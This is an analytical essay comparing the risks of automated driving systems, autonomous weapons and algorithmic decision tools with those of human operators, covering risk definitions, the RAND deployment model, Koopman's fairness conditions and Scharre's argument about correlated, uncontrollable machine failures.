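# Comparing the risks of automated systems and human operators in vehicles, weapons and decisions

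## What is being compared, and what counts as a new risk

Automation is the transfer of all or part of a task from a person to a device. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, used much the same definition in a talk that appears in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018). To show how broad it is, he gave the example of the unmanned, bomb-carrying balloons that Austrian forces used to attack Venice in 1849.

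Automated systems now perform tasks in which an ordinary mistake can kill people or take away their freedom. Most of the argument is about three kinds of system. An *automated driving system* does all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo's robotaxis are an example. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can do this. A *decision system* is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as a program that scores defendants to help a judge decide who gets bail. The *operator* is the person or system performing the task. The *human benchmark* for a machine is the rate at which human operators do harm.

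Public debate seldom treats these systems alike. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) accuses philosophers of a double standard because they look forward to driverless cars but condemn autonomous weapons, though almost every objection to the weapons (they may malfunction, hackers may seize them, they may misread a complicated scene) also applies to the cars. Dombrovszki doubts that telling a soldier from a civilian is harder for software than coping with city traffic, where a police officer may be directing cars in place of the traffic lights, but admits that this is speculation. The parallel is useful but incomplete, because a weapon that hits a person may have done exactly what its users wanted, while a car that hits a person has failed. Before anyone can count a weapon's errors, they have to decide which of its killings were errors.

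### Degrees of human involvement

In all three fields a person may decide, approve, hold a veto or be absent.

| The person | Driving | Weapons | Decisions about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| decides | A driver steers and the car only gives warnings | A remote pilot picks the target and fires | A judge sets bail with a risk score among the papers |
| approves | The car proposes a lane change and waits for consent | The system proposes a target and waits for consent | Software suggests a diagnosis and a doctor signs it |
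| can veto | The car steers and brakes while the driver watches | An air defence gun fires unless a sailor stops it | Software refuses a benefit unless an official steps in |
| is absent | A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel | A weapon searches for targets out of contact with its users | Software refuses a loan and nobody reads the file |

Engineers who work on unmanned aircraft call the first three rows direct control, management by consent and management by exemption. Military writers more often say that a person is "in the loop" (deciding or approving), "on the loop" (watching, with a veto) or "out of the loop".

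A risk is not new merely because no person took the last step, since old devices already fill much of this table. Land mines, which long predate computers, belong in the bottom row because nobody decides who will tread on them. For decades, air defence guns have had a setting in which the sailor can only veto. A points formula for loan or parole applications takes most of the decision away from the clerk, even if the clerk works it out on paper. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who spoke at the same forum as Ito, compared artificial intelligence to a bureaucracy or a policy because all of them fix certain decisions in advance.

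Institutions also change where a system belongs in the table, and they are not currently all moving in the same direction. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to include an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Carmakers, meanwhile, have found reasons to keep the driver in charge that relate to how the industry classifies its systems.

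SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts vehicle automation into six levels. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes them in everyday words in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 0 the car offers warnings and emergency interventions. At Level 1 it helps continuously with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. In all three cases the person is driving. At Level 3 the system drives and the person must take over on request. At Level 4 it needs no human driver inside a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none on any road in any conditions. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*.

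The levels in SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describe roles, not how well anyone performs them. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. This matters when interpreting crash statistics, because a crash at Level 2 is evidence about a person and a machine together.

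SAE meant the scheme as a technical description, but it now matters for liability too. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward and the driver below it. Cost, weak demand and slow regulation have also counted against Level 3. BMW is dropping its "eyes-off" system from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Even Level 4 vehicles have support from remote human assistants, so a robotaxi fleet's safety record partly reflects how well its staff perform. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, has published guidance on how to train and assess these assistants.

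The usual reference for weapons is the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, in the wording given by DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive uses "operator" only for a person. Its definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they can attack without that person's intervention. Dombrovszki reserves the term for weapons that no person supervises, and so could write in 2021 that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. By the Pentagon's definition, navies had already owned them for years, so people who agree on the facts about a weapon such as the Phalanx can still disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet.

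The definition is likely to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year thereafter. Governments have not agreed on binding rules. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the states discussing these weapons in Geneva gave their experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. Anews also notes that the person who activates a weapon that fits the definition may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where.

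### What a risk is

Many risk analysts start from a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, offered when the safety of nuclear reactors was the great public controversy. To state the risk of a course of action is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad is it? Each possible accident then gives a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

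R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Engineers often reduce the set to one figure, the expected damage per year, by multiplying the probability of an event in a year by its damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives this textbook version alongside the more general one. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" misleading, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent mishap. Suppose one system kills ten people every year, and another kills nobody for 99 years and a thousand people in the hundredth. Both average ten deaths a year, but an insurer or government would treat them differently. They differ in *tail risk*, the chance of rare outcomes far worse than the average.

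Kaplan and Garrick would therefore have analysts draw a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The curves for two operators can cross when one does less harm on most days but more on the worst day. Which operator is safer then depends on how much worse we judge a large disaster to be than many small ones. Analysts must also judge how far along the curve to look. Risk engineers, including Haugen and Rausand in *Risk Assessment*, distinguish the worst accident that is physically possible from the worst that is reasonably believable, and arguments about tail risk can easily shift from one to the other.

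To compare counts of harm, one has to divide them by *exposure*, the amount of activity that produced them, such as miles driven, engagements fought or cases decided. Ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the rate of ten crashes in a hundred million. The miles also have to be driven in similar conditions, since a fleet that stays on dry city streets faces different hazards from drivers in general. Evaluators must also choose which humans to compare the system with. China's first national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect in July 2027, requires them to match an attentive and qualified driver, according to the Russian site Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. That is a stricter test than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or drowsy.

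Even a well-chosen rate is uncertain, for two reasons that people often confuse. The first is *chance variation*. A fleet whose true long-run rate is four injuries a year will have two in some years and seven in others, even if nothing about the cars changes. The second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which in this example means that nobody knows the true rate is four. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish the two by using "frequency" for what one would count if one could repeat the activity a great many times, and "probability" for how much one knows about that frequency. In their fuller definition, each scenario has a spread of possible frequencies instead of a single number, so the single risk curve becomes a family of curves.

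If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a new system that is exactly as dangerous has about a 90% chance of driving 10 million miles without killing anyone. A system five times as dangerous still has about a 61% chance, so a clean record over that distance hardly distinguishes between the two.

Risk in this sense depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. They also respond to a critic who says that every list of scenarios is incomplete and that the accidents to fear are those nobody has thought of. They answer by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. They add that the objection is no reason to prefer one option over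 another, since every option has unlisted accidents.

That last step is too hasty when comparing people with machines. Both have an "other" category, but by Kaplan and Garrick's method its probability should shrink as experience accumulates without surprises. People have been driving cars for well over a century, far longer than anyone has observed a new automated system.

### Four meanings of "new"

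Given this account of risk, a claim that machines bring new risks can mean four things. One example, a car striking a pedestrian, can show how they differ.

A new risk may mean a kind of accident that did not exist before. Lin told the National Academy of Engineering's forum that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a machine take it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. If a car drives through a crossing for that reason and hits someone, the crash results from an error that human drivers do not make. Whether it is a new kind of accident depends on how narrowly the kinds are defined. Every scenario on a risk analyst's list is a category (Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes), and in the category "missed a stop sign" this crash is not new. A fair test is whether the old safeguards still work, and breath tests and rest periods do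 not prevent errors caused by tape on a sign.

In other cases, the accident is familiar and only its frequency or clustering has changed. Human drivers sometimes fail to brake in time for people who step out between parked vans. If automated cars do this half as often per mile, the risk is of the same kind but smaller. If a faulty update makes every car in a fleet do it in the same week, the total over many years might still be no higher, but the risk curve has a longer tail because so many accidents can happen close together.

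A third possibility is that the accident stays the same and only our knowledge of its probability changes. Police and insurers have counted pedestrian deaths for generations. For an automated system on roads or in weather where it has driven little, the best estimate might equal the human rate, but with a range of reasonable estimates many times wider. That range can stay wide because of *opacity*, the inability of users, overseers or builders to tell why a system acted as it did or what it will do in a new case.

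The last meaning of a new risk is that the accident falls on someone else, or that nobody answers for it. Lin described a car that passes between a school bus and a cyclist and must give one of them more room. A driver does this by instinct and differently each time. A programmer who writes a rule for it shifts some risk from one group of road users to another in every car that runs the software, and Lin noted that law and ethics treat a premeditated choice differently from a reflex. Ito used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the driver who must supervise an automated car on a road too dull to hold anyone's attention, and who takes the blame when it crashes. Some philosophers fear the opposite, a *responsibility gap* in which no one can fairly be blamed. Kaplan and Garrick's scheme can include who gets hurt, because it allows several types of damage. It doesn't include who is accountable,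 so no risk curve can settle the matter for someone who cares most about that.

Some people judge machines by their results and think the job should go to whichever operator, human or machine, does less harm for the same exposure, even if the machine's accidents look strange. Others argue that machines fail in ways people do not, and that a good average can hide new kinds of accidents, accidents that harm many people at once, or accidents whose probability nobody can yet estimate. Still others believe that certain decisions, especially to kill or imprison someone, should be made by a person who can be held accountable, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

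## The case for judging machines by their results

The argument for going by results is short enough to set out in premises.

1. What matters morally in choosing an operator is how much harm people suffer.
2. Human operators do a great deal of harm.
3. In some tasks a machine does less harm for the same exposure.
4. For as long as people keep doing those tasks, they cause deaths and injuries that the machine would have prevented.
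5. A harm is no worse because the error behind it is unfamiliar.

Supporters conclude that machines should soon take over the tasks in which they do less harm than people. Hardly anyone disputes that people do a great deal of harm. On US roads, 39,254 people died in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. But supporters must show separately for each task that a machine does less harm, and they have far more evidence for cars than for weapons.

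### Driverless cars

The journalist Kelsey Piper argues for judging self-driving cars by their results in *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument as a reply to a Bloomberg article by Zipper (2026). Zipper had pointed to mistakes that a human driver would not make, such as driving into floodwater or through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. Piper responds that we should compare how often the car does something dangerous that a person would not with how often it avoids something dangerous that a person would have done. Piper puts Waymo's rate of serious crashes at 80% to 90% below the human rate, and concludes that "people are going to die if we indulge uncertainty that isn't actually there".

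Piper makes this claim only for Waymo, because cities decide about particular companies. Piper compares judging all robotaxis together to judging a Boeing 737 by the crashes of home-built planes. This makes the argument stronger but also narrower, since one fleet's good record doesn't show that a newcomer's cars are safe.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who treats crash victims, compared Waymo's record to a medical trial in a New York Times essay that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Researchers stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo, and Slotkin thinks Waymo's results are that clear. *AI vs. Human Drivers* also includes an opposing analogy from someone who wrote a book on automated driving, who argues that a drug company whose trial had killed people could not excuse itself by saying that cancer would have killed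 them anyway.

The second analogy is wrong about trials. Patients often die in them, and investigators compare the number of deaths with and without the drug. But the analogy does point to two weaknesses in Slotkin's version. Pedestrians haven't agreed to take part, as patients in a trial have. Trials also usually assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, while anyone assessing Waymo has to build the comparison group afterwards from records of human crashes. Slotkin does want independent checks on the companies' data, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

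Slotkin answered the objection about unfamiliar errors in an NHPR interview, *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025). Waymos had been passing stopped school buses. Slotkin called this serious, but said that impatient human drivers do it hundreds of thousands of times a year and that a software update can quickly correct a robot. However, Skeptic reports that officials in Austin recorded more incidents after an update, so the correction was slower than Slotkin suggested. Slotkin also said that people tolerate recklessness in human drivers but want robots to be perfect, and that the right standard lies somewhere in between. This is more cautious than the premises above, under which any real improvement is enough.

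### Weapons without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the argument as it applies to weapons. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts with how soldiers behave. In a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels.

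Arkin argues that a machine could do better. It has no need to protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot first. It feels no anger at the death of a comrade. It could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new information to what one already believes. Arkin cites this habit as one likely reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Mayer, in *Ethical Issues Raised by the Increasing Deployment of Autonomous, Computer-Driven Military Technologies*, adds that machines do not tire.

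Some of these advantages come from taking the soldier out of danger, which a remotely piloted drone also does. A drone pilot in Nevada has no more need to shoot first than a robot has. Arkin notes that drones have been misused even with a human operator in charge, so removing the danger is evidently not enough to prevent misuse. A weapon with no desire for revenge could also still be used to kill civilians deliberately. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage, and a commander with either aim could order such a weapon to do it. Arkin acknowledges that armies may be reluctant to let robots refuse orders.

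The most obvious objection is that Arkin was describing machines that did not exist, which Arkin concedes. In the 2010 article, Arkin writes that it is "too early to tell" whether the project will succeed, and lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects machines to outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and considers this more plausible in wars between states than in counterinsurgency. If they do, Arkin thinks using them might be a moral duty. Until then, Arkin supports a moratorium on deploying them, but not an outright ban.

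Arkin argues only that a weapon should replace soldiers if it breaks the laws of war less often than they do in the same circumstances. Someone can accept that and still oppose every autonomous weapon now on sale, on the grounds that none meets this condition. Evidence that soldiers behave badly shows that the human benchmark is low, but not that any machine meets it.

### Inconsistent judges and doctors

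In decisions about people, the argument rests on a kind of human error that is hard to see in any single case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. They call this unwanted variation *noise* and distinguish it from *bias*, which is consistent error in one direction. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, describes one of their illustrations, in which a person tries several times to stop a watch at ten seconds without looking. If the attempts average nine seconds, the missing second is bias, and the scatter of the attempts around that average is noise.

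Statisticians combine the two in one measure, the average of the squared errors:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Someone whose laps alternate between eight and twelve seconds has no bias at all, yet is two seconds out every time. The same goes for a court whose sentences are right on average. Half the defendants may be serving too long and the other half too little, and these errors do not cancel out for the people in prison.

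A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same case every time, so it has no noise. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms therefore reduce both errors and unequal treatment, but concedes that they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it. In a remark published by Thought Economics, he said that where lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces noise and bias, the moral case for it "starts to look really strong".

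The formula also shows how a consistent algorithm can do worse than inconsistent judges. If the judges have no bias and a noise of two, and the algorithm has no noise but a bias of three, their mean squared errors are four and nine respectively. Consistency therefore helps only if the algorithm's bias is small enough. The Michigan Law Review piece adds that *Noise* treats machine learning as a list of rules written by a programmer, when the computer actually derives its rules from examples. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but thinks it needs empirical and technical qualifications before anyone acts on it.

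In the lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein says that algorithms that outperform people usually don't do so by a spectacular margin, and that people with local knowledge may sometimes do better. The lecture's main example is a study of bail in which an algorithm could have reduced crime without jailing more people, or jailed fewer people without increasing crime. Judging by results is easy in this case because the algorithm reduces one harm without increasing the other. Where a program prevents some crimes by jailing more innocent people, someone has to decide how many prevented crimes justify jailing one more innocent person, and they can't work that out from error rates.

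### What waiting costs

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, built a model to examine whether a government should allow driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers or wait for better ones. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, users enter their own assumptions about how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, how much people will travel, whether ordinary cars will become safer and whether older driverless cars can be upgraded. The model then calculates the yearly deaths with and without driverless cars.

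If total travel stays the same, the core of the calculation is simple:

lives saved in a year = *D* × *a* × *s*

where *D* is the number of deaths there would have been without driverless cars, *a* is the share of miles that they drive and *s* is how much safer they are than people. With 40,000 deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles save 40 lives. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles save 28,800.

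RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. In the other, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80% of miles in 30 years because buyers trust them more. By 2070, the early start saves 1.1 million lives and the late start 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and starting early saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. They compared a safety threshold of 10% with thresholds of 75% and 90%, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports.

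A simplified version of RAND's calculation shows why the two futures differ. It assumes 40,000 deaths a year without driverless cars, no growth in travel, and straight-line adoption and improvement. The totals are lower than RAND's, but the ratio between the two futures is almost the same.

| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070, early start | Lives saved by 2070, waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's two futures | 840,000 | 432,000 |
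| Cars become nearly perfect by 2035 even without public use, and go on sale then | 840,000 | 576,000 |
| Early cars never get beyond 10% safer | 96,000 | 432,000 |
| A crash leads to a ban in 2025, and nearly perfect cars return in 2041 | 406,000 | 432,000 |

Only about 7% of the early start's 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The rest are saved later, because the fleet is already large when the cars become good. The result therefore depends mainly on the assumption that adoption takes decades and begins when the first cars go on sale. If most buyers would wait until the cars were nearly perfect anyway, much of the early start's advantage would disappear. In the simplified version, waiting saves more lives if the early cars stop improving before they are about 46% safer than people.

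The ban is the most awkward case for anyone who wants to move fast. Five years of early use save fewer than 3,000 lives, but bringing nearly perfect cars back a year later than the cautious policy would have introduced them costs about 28,000. Kalra saw this danger. She told RAND that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could bring the industry to a halt, with possibly the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right moment probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

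Early deployment could increase deaths rather than reduce them if either of two more assumptions is wrong. One is that cheap rides won't lead people to travel much more. An 11% rise in miles would cancel out the benefit of a car that is 10% safer. The other is that the first cars are safer, which a regulator has to establish from limited data. If Piper's figures are right, Waymo's cars are already close to what Kalra and Groves called nearly perfect, at least for serious crashes. The choice between deploying early and waiting is more pressing for companies with weaker records.

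Zipper also objects that other measures, such as protected bike lanes and automatic speed limiters, might save lives more cheaply. Piper replies that cities can have those as well, and that allowing Waymo costs taxpayers nothing. That seems right as an argument for allowing Waymo, though it would not justify a subsidy.

### Who gains and who loses

A lower total number of deaths can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, raises this objection in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where he imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on US roads in 2022. If that number tripled to about 22,500, total road deaths would still be far below the present 40,000 or so, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would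 die each year.

In another of Koopman's examples, road deaths fall to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. Koopman uses both examples to argue that hardly anyone judges safety by the total number of deaths alone, and stresses that neither is a prediction.

Someone who judges machines by their results can partly answer this objection. If all the deaths follow one pattern, engineers know exactly what to repair, so the machine should be compared with its corrected version as well as with human drivers. The pedestrian deaths are harder to address because there may be no single fault to repair. One could count a pedestrian's death as worse than a passenger's, but Koopman rejects any such weighting because it lets one group's safety outweigh another's. He proposes instead that a fleet must, at a minimum, do no more harm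 overall than comparable human drivers, not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and obey the rules of the road unless there is good reason not to.

The two sides disagree less in practice than the tone of the debate suggests. Koopman says that an imperfect fleet which meets all his conditions should not have to wait for further improvement, and he accepts that those conditions may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. Slotkin reads Waymo's data as showing far fewer pedestrians struck, so the conflict may not arise for Waymo.

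### How much safer the public wants machines to be

Public opinion of self-driving cars is much less favourable than the results argument would recommend. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* describes a September 2025 poll in which 28% of American respondents said their town should allow self-driving cars and 41% said it should ban them. No group had a majority in favour. Those who wanted a ban mostly cited concerns about safety and trust. The question was about permission, so the answers do not show how much safer than a human driver a car would have to be for respondents to accept it. Some opponents might accept a car that was five times safer, while others might refuse any car that put drivers out of work.

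Supporters of the cars tend to see such attitudes as a bias. Skeptic cites the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A robotaxi that hits a child makes the news, while most drunk drivers who kill someone do not. Slotkin told NHPR that people fear what they cannot control, and gave the example of people who trust themselves to drive after two drinks but fear a robot that is statistically safer.

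Control can matter for a better reason, though. If a driver who is always sober and attentive has half the average risk, a car that is 10% safer than average is 1.8 times as dangerous for her as driving herself, and she would be right to refuse the ride. She would have much less reason to want the car banned for others, since it might replace a drunk driver who would otherwise have hit her.

Uncertainty can justify a margin too. Suppose the data are so sparse that a fleet's true crash rate could be twice the best estimate. A regulator who wants to be confident that the fleet is no worse than people must require an estimate of at most half the human rate. If more data show that the true rate is unlikely to be more than 20% above the estimate, an estimate 17% below the human rate is enough. Koopman adds that a good record may not hold after a software update or a move to a new city, which is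 a reason to keep some margin even for an experienced fleet.

A rough way to tell caution from prejudice is to see whether the safety margin someone demands changes with the evidence. If the demand comes from uncertainty, it should shrink as the system accumulates relevant miles and grow again when the system changes substantially. Someone who asks for the same tenfold margin after a hundred million miles as after one million is no longer doing so because they doubt the crash rate. They may be biased, or they may have an objection that doesn't depend on the crash rate.

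## The case that machines fail in ways people do not

A crash rate measures how often a system has crashed in the conditions where it has operated. Some engineers and military analysts argue that a machine with a low crash rate can still be dangerous for reasons that the rate does not reflect.

1. An average rate of harm summarises past conditions.
2. Whether a machine fails depends on the conditions, and some that matter may not have occurred yet.
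3. Many machines run the same software, so a condition that defeats one can defeat all of them at once.
4. People's mistakes differ from one person to the next, so people seldom all fail together.

If machines fail together, they can do less harm than people on average and still be more likely to cause a disaster. Suppose each of 100 drivers has a 1% chance of crashing on any given day, independently of the others. They average one crash a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in 13 million. Now suppose 100 automated cars share software that fails only in some rare condition. The condition has a 0.5% chance of occurring on any given day, and when it does, all 100 cars crash. They average half a crash a day, but there is a 61% chance that their first 100 days pass without any. The fleet would then have completed 10,000 car-days of driving, but because every car has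 the same fault, this provides only 100 days' evidence about it.

The premises show only that such a danger is possible. Its importance depends on whether real machines fail this way, and how badly.

### Weapons that nobody can stop

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) applied this reasoning to weapons. In a later book, *Army of None*, Scharre, who had been an infantry soldier in Afghanistan, compares the danger to a fault in ordinary machine guns. A small metal part, the sear, stops the gun when the gunner releases the trigger. If the sear wears out, the gun keeps firing until someone breaks the ammunition belt or the bullets run out. In 2007 a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers. It probably swung towards them by chance, whereas a runaway autonomous weapon would be aiming at its targets.

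Scharre therefore looks at a weapon's *damage potential*, the harm it could do between starting to fail and being stopped by a person. It depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how long a person takes to intervene and how many other weapons share the fault. Roughly:

wrong attacks = *n* × min(*r* × *t*, *m*)

where *n* is the number of weapons with the fault, *r* is the attacks each makes per minute, *t* is the minutes until someone stops them and *m* is the number of shots each carries. A weapon that attacks twice a minute makes six wrong attacks if someone stops it after three minutes. If nobody can reach it and it carries 20 missiles, it makes 20. Fifty such weapons make 1,000.

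Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical, to show how much depends on human control. He supposes that all four have the same faulty sensor, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | Hit one wrong target close to the intended one |
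| Harpy, a single-use drone | It searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | Hit one wrong target anywhere in that area |
| Reusable drone with human approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area but a person approves each target | Hit a wrong target if the person misses the error, after which the person can refuse the rest |
| Reusable drone without approval (hypothetical) | It searches for 8 to 24 hours and attacks by itself | Hit wrong targets until its missiles run out |

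The reusable drone may also start a war even when its sensors work correctly. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it can't come back. But a reusable drone can patrol a border during a crisis, and it could attack a genuine enemy radar before its government has decided to fight.

Financial software has run out of control much as a weapon might. In 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital began placing a flood of mistaken orders. Its engineers were at hand, but the developers had not built in an off switch. In the 45 minutes it took to stop the software, the firm lost $460 million, which was more than all its assets.

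Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control. But in *Army of None* he calls the point that people also make mistakes "a red herring". If a machine does part of a job better, he would give it that part and keep a person who can stop it, as airlines use autopilots but keep pilots. He is concerned with how much damage the weapon could do when it fails, and whether we can accept that damage.

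This argument is persuasive where a person can be kept in the loop with few drawbacks. It is less persuasive when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and Scharre accepts supervised automatic fire then. The person may also offer less protection than Scharre hopes. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warns in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that more automation can leave the person working with a machine struggling to understand what it is doing.

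Bradford Tousley, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told Scharre that he doubted a war could run out of control as fast as a stock market. Even a hypersonic missile might take 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, which gives people time to respond. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare. But that time helps only if someone can still call the weapon back, which may be impossible once a Harpy is in the air.

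### Errors of perception

Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, compares the errors of driverless cars with those of chatbots. A language model guesses the next word from patterns in its training text, and a car's perception software makes a similar guess about what its sensors are picking up. Cummings argues that neither understands the situation, so either can be badly wrong about something its training did not cover.

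Research on image recognition suggests why such errors can come with great confidence. In an experiment that Scharre describes, neural networks were more than 99.6% sure that pictures of static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers, explained this to Scharre using a network that learns to separate light dots from dark ones. It draws a line between the two groups, and the further a new dot lies from the line, the surer the network is. In the simplest such model:

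confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the distance from the line. At a distance of 1 the model is 73% sure, and at 5 it is over 99% sure, even if none of its training examples lay further out than 2. It can be most confident where it has no experience at all.

The best-documented case involving a car is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) reconstructs the crash from the official investigation. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited another second to check for a false alarm, as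 its designers had intended.

A driver who saw Herzberg but was unsure what she was would hardly have forgotten which way she was walking, so in that respect the error was unlike a human one. But people had chosen to discard the record of her movements, build in the delay and switch off the car's original emergency braking. Macrae concludes that automation moves human fallibility to other places, such as the design office, rather than removing it.

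Engineers can repair each such fault once they find it, but there may be too many to find. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns that road hazards may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that much of the danger comes from a huge number of very rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of hazard and a fleet meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. After 10 million miles, it will have met fewer than a tenth of them, and repairing every fault found so far will leave over 90% of the danger in place. If the same danger came from ten common hazards, the fleet would have met each about 100 times.

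This makes a fleet harder to improve, but the crash rate still accounts for rare hazards as long as conditions stay the same, because they cause crashes too. The rate is misleading when conditions change or when a rare hazard strikes many cars at once.

### Normal accidents

Scharre and UNIDIR both draw on a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts with no obvious connection can affect each other in unforeseen ways. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next with no slack for people to intervene.

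Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and caused it to shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown it. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Because of a faulty light, the staff didn't know it was still open. All this took 13 seconds. The staff needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and well over two hours to discover the open one. Each fault was minor, but no one had planned for them to happen together.

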